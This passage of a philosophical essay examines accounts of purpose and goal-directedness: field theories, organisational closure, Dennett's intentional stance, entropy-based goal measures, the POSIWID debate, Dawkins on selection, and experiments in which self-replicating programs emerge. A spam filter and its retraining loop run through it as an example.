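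McShea's main claim is that in every goal-directed system we know of, a small thing moves or changes inside a larger *field* that directs it. A bacterium swims up a chemical gradient towards food, and the torpedo travels through the sound that spreads out from the ship. A field is any physical structure that acts over a wide area and stays stable long enough to guide what is inside it. One billiard ball hitting another doesn't count, because its effect is local. McShea offers his claim as a generalisation from known cases, not as a definition.

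The theory gives a simple explanation of persistence. Wherever a current carries the bacterium, the gradient is there too. McShea contrasts this with a car that follows a list of stored instructions for every turn of the wheel. Such a car is possible, but the slightest error would put it off course for good. He agrees with Rosenblueth and his co-authors about how a torpedo works, but thinks that their attention to its electronics hides the importance of the sound outside. (He also applies the theory to whole evolving lineages, a more contentious step.)

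McShea goes too far, however, in calling the field the only possible source of information about the goal. In one of his own examples, sea turtles return to breed on the beach where they hatched. They navigate by the Earth's magnetic field and apparently learn its local pattern when young. Two turtles from different beaches can swim through the same water in the same field and head in different directions. Each turtle can tell from the field where it is, but their goals differ because of what each has stored. McShea allows that fields affect different things differently and that internal mechanisms matter, so he could accept this point and still keep most of the theory.

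### Systems that keep themselves going

A marble and its bowl still exist after the marble stops rolling, but an animal that stops breathing, eating and repairing its tissues will soon cease to exist. Several philosophers and biologists think the tests of persistence and plasticity miss this difference.

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for a network of processes that keeps making its own components within a physical boundary. Their standard example was a living cell. García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that Maturana and Varela originally called such systems purposeless and thought that purposes belonged only to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 article published after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that living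 things have a purpose of their own, which is to maintain themselves.

Later versions of the idea describe organisms in terms of constraints. A *constraint* is a structure that channels a process, as an artery channels blood. In an organism the constraints depend on one another: the heart drives blood through the arteries, and the blood feeds the tissues that keep both the arteries and the heart in repair. The term for this mutual dependence is *closure*. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use it to define function. On their account, a trait has a function if and only if:

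1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it makes distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. The oxygen we breathe fails condition 2 because our bodies don't make it, so it is useful to us but has no function in this sense. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting and vaporising wax, drawing in air and staying hot enough to burn. But it does all this as a single pattern, without building separate parts for separate jobs, so condition 3 rules out functions within it.

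The account keeps one of the selection view's main attractions, that a function helps explain why its bearer exists. My heart is still here today partly because it was pumping yesterday. But the explanation depends only on the animal's own life, not on its ancestors. The first butterfly's eyespots therefore have a function as soon as they save its life, and so does the swampman's heart once it is keeping him alive. A trait that selection once favoured but that no longer helps its owner has lost its function.

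The account also counts more effects as functions than the selection view does. Mossio and colleagues suggest that the noise of the heart can have a secondary function if it helps doctors diagnose disease and so keep patients and their hearts alive. Noses may similarly have the secondary function of holding up glasses. Many readers will find this odd, although the account ranks such functions below pumping blood and warming air, which belong to a more basic way of staying alive.

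In *Biological Organization*, Bich argues that self-maintenance alone is not a sufficient basis for purpose, because organisms also change what they do to suit their circumstances. When blood glucose is too high, cells in the pancreas release insulin, which promotes glucose storage. When it is too low, other cells release glucagon, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen back into glucose. This is negative feedback again, but an animal that failed to regulate its glucose would die, whereas most machines don't depend on what they regulate to keep existing. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees would last just as well in a room at 10.

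### Parasites, sperm and beneficiaries

Sperm do not help the animal that makes them survive, so they seem to fail condition 1. Mossio and his co-authors accept that reproductive traits have no function within the individual, and propose looking for their function in a larger system that lasts through the generations, in which parents produce offspring that will produce sperm in turn. Bich, who calls this solution possible but controversial, reports Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez's objection that once the system includes earlier generations, the organisational account becomes a theory about history. Its supporters reply that this history is one of self-maintenance, not natural selection. That is a real difference, but they can no longer claim that the account depends only on what a system is doing now.

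Parasites are a harder case for the organisational account. *Toxoplasma gondii* changes the behaviour of infected mice in ways that help it spread, for example by making them less afraid of cats, the animals in which it reproduces sexually. Capraru points out in *Teleological functional explanations* that this helps neither the mouse nor the combined system of mouse and parasite, since both end when a cat eats the mouse. On the organisational account, then, the change has no function, although it plainly serves to spread the parasite. A supporter could again appeal to a larger system, this time many generations of parasites and their mouse and cat hosts. Capraru would presumably call this ad hoc, and it also makes the account hard to test, since for almost any trait someone could find a larger system that it helps to sustain.

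García-Valdecasas asks who benefits. In a cycle of three kinds of molecule, A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. Each helps keep the cycle going, but the cycle is not for the benefit of any of the molecules, since it only produces more of them. García-Valdecasas thinks closure has the same gap, because it describes how parts sustain one another without showing that they form an individual that can be better or worse off. In his view, forming such an individual would take a further constraint that unifies the others and keeps them from falling apart.

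Mossio and his co-authors can answer that the molecular cycle doesn't build differentiated parts, and that in an organism the beneficiary is the system that would otherwise cease to exist. How good this answer is depends on what we mean by "purpose". Closure supplies a standard of success and failure, because some ways of working keep the organism alive and others don't. But it doesn't show that continuing to exist is *good* for the organism. Bedau makes the same point about the whirlpool in a draining bath, which needs a supply of water but isn't better off for getting it. Anyone who shares that intuition will want a further argument that plants have interests and whirlpools don't.

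### Contributing to an organism's goals

In a related account from 1976, the philosopher Christopher Boorse argued that a part's function is its contribution to the goals of the whole, using the cybernetic definition of goals. On this view, the eye's function is to aid sight because that is how it serves the organism's goals. Boorse's account inherits the problem of the marble, and Mossio and his co-authors add that it can't distinguish functions from lucky accidents.

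*Rethinking Biological Functions*, by Dong and Piccinini, defends a newer version that drops the cybernetic definition. It defines a function as a regular contribution by a type of trait to one of the four biological goals of survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Requiring the contribution to be regular excludes accidental benefits. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office, headaches do not gain the function of saving people from bombs. The account also allows for trade-offs, so it is not a malfunction when digestion slows during hard exercise because blood goes to the muscles.

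With reproduction on the list, sperm and *Toxoplasma* are not a problem. The list itself is the weakness. Dong and Piccinini describe its items as goals that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing, but helping others doesn't seem to be such a goal, since some solitary species seem to manage without much of it. Perhaps the list works because it fits what biologists already regard as functions.

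The biologist Michael Levin applies the language of goals to the parts of an organism as well as the whole. A salamander that loses a leg grows another and stops when the leg is complete. On Levin's view, the cells collectively pursue a goal, the correct anatomy, and coordinate partly through electrical signals. Cells, organs and whole animals would then all have goals. The regrowth of a leg is plastic and persistent, but it doesn't follow that cells have agency in the way an animal does when it considers what would happen if it acted differently. Levin's proposal is most useful as a reminder to specify which system has the goal, since a part and the whole may regulate different things.

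### The filter and the company that retrains it

On all these views, the spam filter has little or no purpose of its own once its training stops. It reads a message and produces a probability, but it receives no signal when that probability is wrong, so it resembles the gun more than the torpedo. It doesn't maintain itself either. Its weights stay the same because a disk stores them, and they would stay the same even if the filter let every fraud through. Bich says of artefacts in general that a tool has goals for its designer or user, and that its goal is not to maintain itself.

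A program with frozen weights can still steer by feedback. A torpedo's wiring doesn't change in flight, but the torpedo steers by feedback because each turn alters what its sensors pick up next. The program does the same when it writes some code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again until the code works. It is goal-directed by the 1943 standard while it is running, although it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

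The company's *retraining loop* is a clearer case of regulation. Suppose the company aims for no more than 2 complaints per 1,000 messages and retrains the filter on fresh labels whenever the rate goes higher. Spammers find a new trick and complaints rise to 6, but retraining brings them back to 2. The next trick requires quite different weights, and retraining brings the rate down again. The process is both persistent and plastic. It can also overshoot, like the badly tuned torpedo. After a wave of bogus charity appeals, retraining might produce a filter that blocks genuine charities too, causing new complaints and perhaps an overcorrection the other way.

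The loop regulates the rate of complaints, not the amount of fraud. If nobody reports a fake charity's touching appeal, there is no error signal, so the loop will never correct for it. The selection view led to a similar conclusion about the weights, based on how they were trained. Here, anyone could reach that conclusion by watching which changes the company reacts to and which it ignores, without knowing the filter's history.

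The loop may also maintain *itself*, as an organism does, but this is more doubtful. The filter keeps customers, whose fees pay the engineers who maintain it. The company also has distinct parts that do different jobs, so the filter appears to meet all three conditions for having a function within the company. However, Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely. A company depends on staff, servers and electricity that it mostly doesn't produce. This dependence alone doesn't rule out self-maintenance, because animals don't produce their own oxygen. But the engineers do most of the maintenance, and they would go on living if the company shut down, whereas the cells of a heart would soon die if the animal died.

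## Purpose as an observer's description

The usefulness of describing a company as maintaining itself may matter more than whether it really does. On the observer view, attributing a purpose to a system means choosing a description of it, and the description is good if it predicts the system's behaviour without too much effort. Ancestors, feedback and beneficiaries matter only if considering them improves the predictions.

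### Predicting a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, you calculate the currents in its circuits, which would take far longer than the game. From the *design stance*, you assume that the machine works as its makers intended and read its program. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as an agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and work out what such an agent ought to play. If only one move saves its queen, you can predict that move without knowing anything about the program.

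For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means behaving in ways that an observer can predict reliably and extensively using the intentional stance. This applies to people too, though an observer can predict far more about a person this way than about a chess computer.

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that purposes are more than a convenient fiction. In his view, a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them. Suppose a row of 1,000 dots alternates between black and white, apart from 10 misprints. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits. Identifying one dot in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so stating the rule and then listing the misprints takes little more than 100. This shorter description exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. If 500 dots broke the rule, listing the exceptions would take about 5,000 bits, so the rule would no longer shorten the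 description.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, the "glider", moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, you can predict that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without updating every cell at each step. Someone could even build a chess computer out of such cells, and the quickest way to predict how that vast area of the grid will change would then be to look for a good chess move.

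*Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts an exchange between Dennett and another philosopher, Robert Nozick. Nozick objected that an extraterrestrial who could calculate all the physics would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people. Dennett replied that the extraterrestrial would still miss something real. It could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dialled the phone and every vibration of his vocal cords as he ordered shares, but it would not see that countless other movements and vibrations would have had the same effect on the market.

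### How much the observer supplies

Dennett partly accepts the view that purpose is an observer's description. He thought that if two interpretations made equally good sense of everything a creature did, no deeper fact could decide between them, though he considered such ties very unlikely. A passage quoted on the blog New Savanna (2018) compares beliefs and desires, as Dennett understands them, to centres of gravity, which are useful in calculations but are not removable parts.

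Glanville (2004), in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, goes much further, arguing that purpose "is generated by the observer and is not part of the system". We usually say that a thermostat's switch controls the boiler, but the boiler's heat also turns the switch on and off, so each controls the other. An observer outside this loop picks out a temperature, calls it the goal and sees the rest as moving towards it. Second-order cybernetics studies observers along with the systems they observe. Observers who count themselves as part of the system lose this outside view, so they can never know whether the system has a goal.

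An observer chooses what to look at, but it doesn't follow that the observer also decides what its purpose is. Suppose one person thinks a thermostat is for keeping the room at 20 degrees, and another thinks it is for burning as much gas as possible. The first expects the boiler to switch off when the room reaches 20 degrees and the second expects it to keep running, so watching the boiler will show which of them is wrong.

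A different worry is that a clever enough observer could find any pattern anywhere. For example, you could match the ripples in a bucket of water to the moves of a chess game. But the ripples would contribute nothing, because your list of matches would have to contain the whole game. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern, which would rule out the bucket. Under this test, patterns depend less on the observer than they do in Dennett's account.

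### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. A system scores highly if assuming that it pursues some goal predicts its behaviour much better than chance does. They write the goal as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and can go towards the cheese or away from it. This mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation runs as follows:

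1. Propose a goal, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how an agent with this goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else about it as possible. In practice, this means finding the most random behaviour that still earns a given average utility. Here, the agent goes towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), where β stands for competence. A β of 0 gives a coin toss, and a very large β gives an agent that almost never misses.
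3. Choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. A probability of 0.8 requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
4. Average the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the score of a coin toss, ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The result is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

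The score measures evidence. If the mouse finds the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, the cheese-seeking model makes those results about 47 times as probable as coin-tossing does. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its failure is no more accidental than the other mouse's success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can make the scores negative for systems that do worse than chance.

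Fitting β separately for each goal is the main improvement on an older method. Under that method, doubling every utility would change the score, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. An agent that values cheese at 2 and no cheese at −2 wants the same thing as one that values them at 1 and −1.

When the goal is unknown, the researchers search through many utility functions and keep the highest score. They tried this in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent upwards. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the official goal fell, because more ways of behaving now reached the target. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares.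 A narrower goal therefore described the agent better than the one it was optimised for.

### Everything maximises something

A search through enough utility functions will find one that any given system maximises, so finding one tells us nothing about the system. Suppose a mouse goes left, right, right, left, wherever the cheese is. It perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. Likewise, a stone is ideally suited to the goal of staying where it is.

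A commenter on the online essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* disputed this with the example of a very stupid agent that moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A forever. If each move shows a preference, B must be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C, which no set of numbers can satisfy. The essay's author replied that a utility function can depend on the whole history, so one that rewards moving in this order will fit. The critic objected that a function fitted only to past behaviour doesn't predict anything. Both are right, so fitting a utility function to past behaviour isn't enough.

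MacDermott and colleagues say we can avoid this problem by defining goals in terms of something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up, or by penalising complicated utility functions.

The first helps but is not enough. In a maze without wind, the mouse's route shows every move it made, so a utility function that may depend on the whole route can reward exactly that route. Someone has to restrict the allowed functions, most naturally to simple ones. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn against scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the set of allowed utility functions is broad enough, any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score, whatever it does.

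The *Telos Margin* essay relies on simplicity throughout. It measures the length of a description by the shortest computer program that will do the job, and defines a system's "telos" as

(B + C) − (U + S).

B is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the system's behaviour, and U is the length of the shortest program for a utility function that the behaviour maximises. S is the number of extra bits needed to pick out this behaviour from all those that maximise the same function. C is the fixed number of bits needed to turn any procedure into a utility function that rewards following it.

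The two extra terms guard against trivial functions. A function that rewards the system for following its own procedure has length B + C, so it gains nothing. A function that assigns every outcome 0 is extremely short, and every behaviour maximises it, but S is then almost as large as B.

The essay's example of a system with a great deal of telos is an imaginary AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. It responds to every obstacle in an ingenious new way, so its behaviour takes a very long time to describe, but its goal can be stated in a line or two. A pocket calculator has almost none, because spelling out what its goal would be, to give the right answer to each sum, takes as long as describing how it calculates. The essay puts human beings somewhere in between.

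This account works rather well for the marble in the bowl. "It is trying to reach the bottom" is hardly shorter than "it rolls downhill", so the marble has hardly any purpose. We can conclude this without asking whether anything benefits.

The paperclip maker is a harder case than the essay suggests. "Consider every possible plan and carry out the one that makes the most paperclips" is itself a short procedure, although it might take longer than the age of the universe to run. If only length counts, B is small and most of the telos disappears. Counting running time as well might help, but it may be better to admit that the saving depends on the observer. Naming the goal tells people a lot because they are already good at working out how to reach goals, while an observer who couldn't plan would learn little from it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and no general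 method can find the shortest program. The formula explains what a purpose would be, but nobody is going to calculate it for a real system.

In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram agrees that we talk about purpose when this seems simpler than describing the mechanism. He proposes a rougher test, which is to look at how much else a system does besides serving its supposed purpose. He compares two simple grid programs that both produce a pattern spreading at a steady rate. One of them, rule 30, also fills the pattern with intricate detail. It is more natural to guess that somebody built the plainer one, rule 254, to make a spreading pattern. Wolfram admits, though, that engineers rarely build anything close to the minimum needed for the purpose.

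### The case against measuring goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking inside a system. It begins by altering the mouse example.

In three versions of the example, a system that seeks the target behaves exactly like one that doesn't. In the first, there is no cheese, so wandering about is as good a way of pursuing it as any other. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse and can't move. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

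These cases are less damaging to the measure than they look. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, which explains all three cases if the black hole really does make both moves equivalent. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest score available there, so the result doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is true, but the measure is only meant to report evidence. A room without cheese provides none, so testing the mouse's interest requires putting the cheese back.

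Their objection about detail is better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can also ask whether cream cheese would do, or legal ownership of the cheese. We could add conditions for ever, and the selection view met much the same difficulty with the dragonfly's mosquito. Experiments can settle some of these questions, because a mouse that wants any cheese will follow a replacement piece and one that wants a particular piece may not. If two descriptions of the goal predict the same behaviour in every situation, an observer who only wants predictions can use either. But there are many situations nobody has tested, and in those, two descriptions that have agreed so far may predict different behaviour.

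Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If the two compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and one might walk away from the cheese as a bluff. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit on scoring AI systems that deal with people and with one another, though Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that it doesn't mean there is nothing to measure.

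Looking inside a system can also fail to reveal its goal. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a test that detects the goal in one may miss it in the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing inside the mouse that represents cheese.

To show how hard it is in practice to identify a network's goal, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained other programs, called *probes*, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

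The experiment can't support a claim that strong. It is easy to find out what one of these networks has learned by giving it points from each task and seeing which ones it sorts correctly. The weights determine the result, so if the networks learned their tasks, the information is probably in the weights and the probes failed to extract it. The networks also only sorted points into two groups, so they had no goals to find by Butlin's standard, which requires learning from the consequences of one's outputs.

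Rajcic and Søgaard claim that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model, not a property of the system itself. But many good measurements are relative in this way. A train's speed is 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to its passengers. We choose the reference point, and the speed relative to it is then a matter of fact. Likewise, once someone has fixed the possible actions, the surroundings and the list of candidate goals, the mouse's score is 0.19 whoever calculates it. It would be wrong to report the score without those choices, and Rajcic and Søgaard mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions. They accept that such measures may be useful in suitable settings, though they would rather observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations.

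### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

In management, the observer view is best known through the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (often shortened to POSIWID), from the British consultant and cyberneticist Stafford Beer. He used it in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, where one of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts from garage to garage. The company perhaps saw this as a way to avoid tying up money in stock, but to Beer, who was waiting for a repair, it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

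Beer was warning managers against taking good intentions as evidence. He also wrote, as quoted in Quality Digest, that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". In a 2001 address (published as Beer (2002), *What is cybernetics?*), he recommended the slogan as a starting point because it stands for "bald fact". But he didn't think the facts pointed to a single purpose. In *The Viable System Model* (an article first published in 1984), he recalls that the worst muddle of his career was over what a health system is for, and says each interested party has its own answer.

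Others have used the slogan more aggressively. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, advises people to start by assuming that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do". In April 2025 the American writer Scott Alexander attacked the slogan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a list of counterexamples. If the purpose of a system is what it does, then a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, the Ukrainian army exists to fight Russia to a stalemate, and New York's buses exist to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone it can, but cancer is hard to cure, and the buses' emissions are a side effect.

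Many readers replied that Alexander had misunderstood the slogan. The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has another purpose at which it succeeds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed, but said that the slogan presents another purpose as the only explanation. A system may also fail because the task is hard, or because the groups involved have conflicting aims. He thought anyone who means the weaker claim should say that instead.

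One reader fell back on Beer's own negative version, that it is pointless to say a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Alexander answered with Iran's intelligence agency, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Observers who believe the agency is trying to keep them out will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages, while those who reject that belief can't predict what it will do next. Similarly, a crew targeted by a torpedo that always misses would still be foolish to ignore it.

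Another reader insisted that, given its budget, the hospital *is* designed to cure 66 per cent. Alexander proposed testing this by prediction. The hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, and if it were about to reach 70 per cent, it would refuse a suggestion for getting back down to 66. Of the two descriptions, only "cure as many as possible" predicts these responses.

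This is the intentional stance again, and it brings Alexander closer to Beer than either side seems to have noticed. Beer told observers to judge a system by its actions, and a hospital's response to a new treatment is an action. The slogan misleads when people judge by results alone. A cure rate depends on both the hospital and the disease, so it doesn't show which of them is responsible for the deaths.

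The weaker reading needs similar care, because people may leave a failure uncorrected when they lack the means to correct it. The failure suggests a hidden purpose only if an easy remedy exists and the people in charge know about it but turn it down. Leah Libresco Sargeant, another commenter, offered a version of this test: if the system could have the good effect without the bad one, would it switch? Alexander liked it but wondered about a charity that pays its chief executive too much. The board and the donors might gladly switch while the chief executive refused. Perhaps the charity then has no single purpose, and an observer would predict more by attributing a separate purpose to each party.

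The blogger nelhage thinks much of the quarrel comes from using one slogan for two pieces of advice. One is to study what a system actually does, which is nearly a truism but helps engineers find faults. The other is to treat persistent harm as evidence that somebody wants it, which assigns blame and is easy to overuse. Alexander conceded that the slogan makes sense for undesigned systems with no people in them, where there are no intentions to confuse with results.

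### Scoring the spam filter

The mouse calculation works for the spam filter too. Suppose 200 messages arrive: 50 frauds, 50 dull newsletters and 100 that users want. Users would mark both the frauds and the newsletters as spam. The filter blocks 45 of the frauds, 45 of the newsletters and 10 of the wanted messages.

| Proposed goal | Decisions that fit | Score (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Block whatever users would mark as spam | 180 of 200 | 0.37 |
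| Block fraud and deliver everything else | 140 of 200 | 0.08 |

Of these two, the better description is matching users' labels.

The filter's higher score (0.37, against the mouse's 0.19) does not show that it is more purposeful, because the score covers only the messages in the sample. If the newsletters are disguised, the filter lets them through, which will surprise anyone who thought its goal was a tidy inbox. By the telos measure, the filter is close to the pocket calculator, because a definition of "what users would mark as spam" precise enough for a computer would probably be about as long as the list of weights.

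How much it helps to attribute a purpose to the filter therefore depends on what the observer already knows. A customer who has never seen the weights, but knows what people find annoying, can predict most of the filter's decisions from a one-sentence statement of its purpose. An engineer who has the weights can calculate every decision exactly and gains nothing from that statement. But the engineer does gain from attributing a purpose to the company's retraining loop. Nobody can list in advance the weights the loop will produce after each new trick by spammers, but the engineer can predict roughly what those weights will achieve from the target of 2 complaints per 1,000 messages.

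## Survival and replication as the purpose of every lasting system

According to the survival view, the one real purpose of every lasting system is to persist and be copied. Squishy Computer's *POSIWID*, an online essay inspired by Stafford Beer's slogan, says that the purpose of wheat is to make more wheat, and that the grain farmers grow it for is a by-product. The spam filter may be similar. It matches users' labels and keeps customers, but these effects may matter only because they lead the company to keep the filter and copy it.

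Three arguments lead to this view, and people often run them together:

1. Things that fail to last disappear, so whatever we find is good at lasting.
2. Where things make copies of themselves, traits that help to spread the copies build up.
3. Staying in existence is a means to almost any goal, so anything with a goal has a reason to stay in existence.

Only the argument about lasting applies to a granite pebble, since it doesn't copy itself or want anything. The arguments about lasting and copying both apply to bacteria. The argument about means applies only to systems that choose actions for their expected results, such as people and perhaps some computer programs.

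### What fails to last disappears

In an online essay, the writer Jamie Freestone argues that an organism that doesn't put survival first will cease to exist before it can achieve anything else. Survival is therefore the final goal of living things, and any behaviour that doesn't serve it tends to die out. Freestone doubts that even survival is a goal in the full sense, but thinks that nothing else better deserves to be called one. The same should hold for AI. If a program that manages someone's diary does nothing that helps it survive, its owner will eventually delete it.

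The reasoning applies even to pebbles. Suppose a beach starts with 1,000 chalk pebbles and 1,000 granite ones, and each year the sea destroys half the remaining chalk and a tenth of the remaining granite. After ten years, the beach has about 349 granite pebbles and one chalk pebble, so a pebble picked at random will almost certainly be hard.

If persistence were enough for purpose, rocks would have more purpose than mice, because they last longer. A defender could restrict the view to things that act to keep themselves going, but this borrows the self-maintenance view's account of purpose, and lasting would no longer explain why a thing has a purpose.

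Another common complaint is that "survivors survive" is empty. Freestone and Squishy Computer both admit that the claim is a tautology but think it is worth stating. It becomes informative once somebody names a trait and measures it independently of survival. A geologist who scratched the pebbles at the start to test their hardness could have predicted which kind would remain, and might have been wrong. But that prediction comes from knowledge of hardness and waves. The tautology implies only that the survivors had some such trait or were lucky.

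A system can exist without putting survival first. Freestone mentions predators that eat too much of their prey and parasites that kill their hosts too quickly, and notes that almost every species that ever lived is extinct. Many systems last a long time while doing things that don't help them last, and some last for a while despite doing things that will eventually destroy them.

### What Dawkins thinks life maximises

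The granite takes up a growing share of a shrinking beach, but no pebble becomes harder than it was at the start. Replicators, by contrast, can multiply, and copying mistakes supply new variants, so small improvements can accumulate.

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1995), in *God's Utility Function*, asks what an engineer who designed living things would have been trying to maximise. A cheetah's teeth, claws and leg muscles suggest that the aim was to kill gazelles, while a gazelle's body suggests that it was to save gazelles and starve cheetahs. Dawkins answers that both animals' bodies maximise the survival of DNA. A stretch of DNA in a cheetah spreads by helping cheetahs catch gazelles, and a stretch in a gazelle spreads by helping gazelles escape. Each DNA molecule soon perishes, but its sequence survives in copies. Dawkins had made this idea famous in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*.

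This idea predicts traits that would be puzzling if each animal's body served its own survival, so it is not a tautology. Male songbirds spend dangerous amounts of time and energy singing, and one researcher claimed that a wild wren had sung itself to death. Genes that make males sing can still spread if females prefer singers. Dawkins also imagines a survey of dead gibbons in which every bone is sometimes broken except the fibula, in the lower leg. Selection would then favour gibbons with a thinner fibula, which could use the spare calcium to strengthen other bones or make more milk. He similarly explains ageing by saying that our ancestors' genes kept them healthy while they were having children but did not preserve their vigour later on.

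These examples also show that "survival" is ambiguous. The singing benefits the wren's genes but harms the wren itself. Groups can be worse off too, as in Dawkins's example of forest trees, which are tall only because their neighbours are.

Suppose that in a forest of short trees each tree produces 90 seeds a year. A taller mutant catches extra light and produces 120, so its descendants spread. Once every tree is tall, none gets extra light, and each produces only 70 seeds because it has to maintain a big trunk. A short tree would now be in deep shade and produce 40, so the forest stays tall. At every stage selection favoured the variant that produced more seeds, yet the number of seeds per tree fell from 90 to 70.

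Dawkins concludes that selection maximises the survival of DNA, not efficiency or the good of the group. But "maximises" is too strong if the trees end up making fewer copies of their DNA than they could have. It would be more accurate to say that selection favours variants that spread faster than their current rivals.

A defender of the survival view can reply that the lasting system is the gene, and that wrens and trees are only the means by which genes last. This deals with the conflict, but the view was supposed to identify the purpose of every lasting system, and it now implies that the wren exists for the sake of something else. It also gives the heart and the kidney the same purpose, so a doctor can't use it to explain what a failing heart has failed to do.

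Dawkins writes that genes "don't care about anything", so he isn't claiming that they want to spread. He also writes that questions about purpose may be inappropriate for a boulder or the universe. His "utility function" is the quantity that selection tends to increase, whether or not anything is aiming at it.

### Programs that copy themselves

Today's plants and animals descend from replicators, so they can't show whether copying would take hold in a world that began without it. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested this with random computer code. They used a tiny programming language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or mark the start and end of a loop. The main experiment ran as follows:

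1. Fill 131,072 strings with 64 random bytes each.
2. Pair the strings at random, join each pair end to end and run the result as a program, which can overwrite any part of itself.
3. Cut each pair in half, put both halves back and start another round.

The researchers didn't score the strings, and no string ever left the pool. Most runs also included a few random mutations.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, strings that copied themselves over their partners took over the pool within 16,000 rounds. The takeover can be fast, because a string that doubles in number each round needs only 16 rounds to go from one copy to half the pool. The team detected takeovers by compressing the contents of the pool, since a file full of copies shrinks far more than a file of random bytes.

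Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. Replicators present by chance at the start don't explain the result. Only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. Even a working replicator planted at the start took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time, partly because the program it was paired with could overwrite it first. About half of the long runs still had a takeover without mutations and with a fixed order of pairings.

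Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. A takeover doesn't show when the first replicator appeared, so Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a direct test. It runs a string against random noise for five generations, along nine separate lines of descent, and checks how many bytes stay the same. Using a slightly different version of the language, they compared interacting programs with strings that they simply generated at random:

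| Source of strings | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs that interact and rewrite each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful data byte counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction is better at finding replicators than plain random bytes, but a suitable mix of random bytes is far better than interaction. With the best mix, changing only one byte in 200 at a time also found replicators sooner than interaction did.

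However, strings that never interact can't take over a pool. In another experiment, the team cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces together beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, in most cases only a little later, but they did not take over. So chance can produce a replicator, but replicators can fill the pool only through copying from one string to another.

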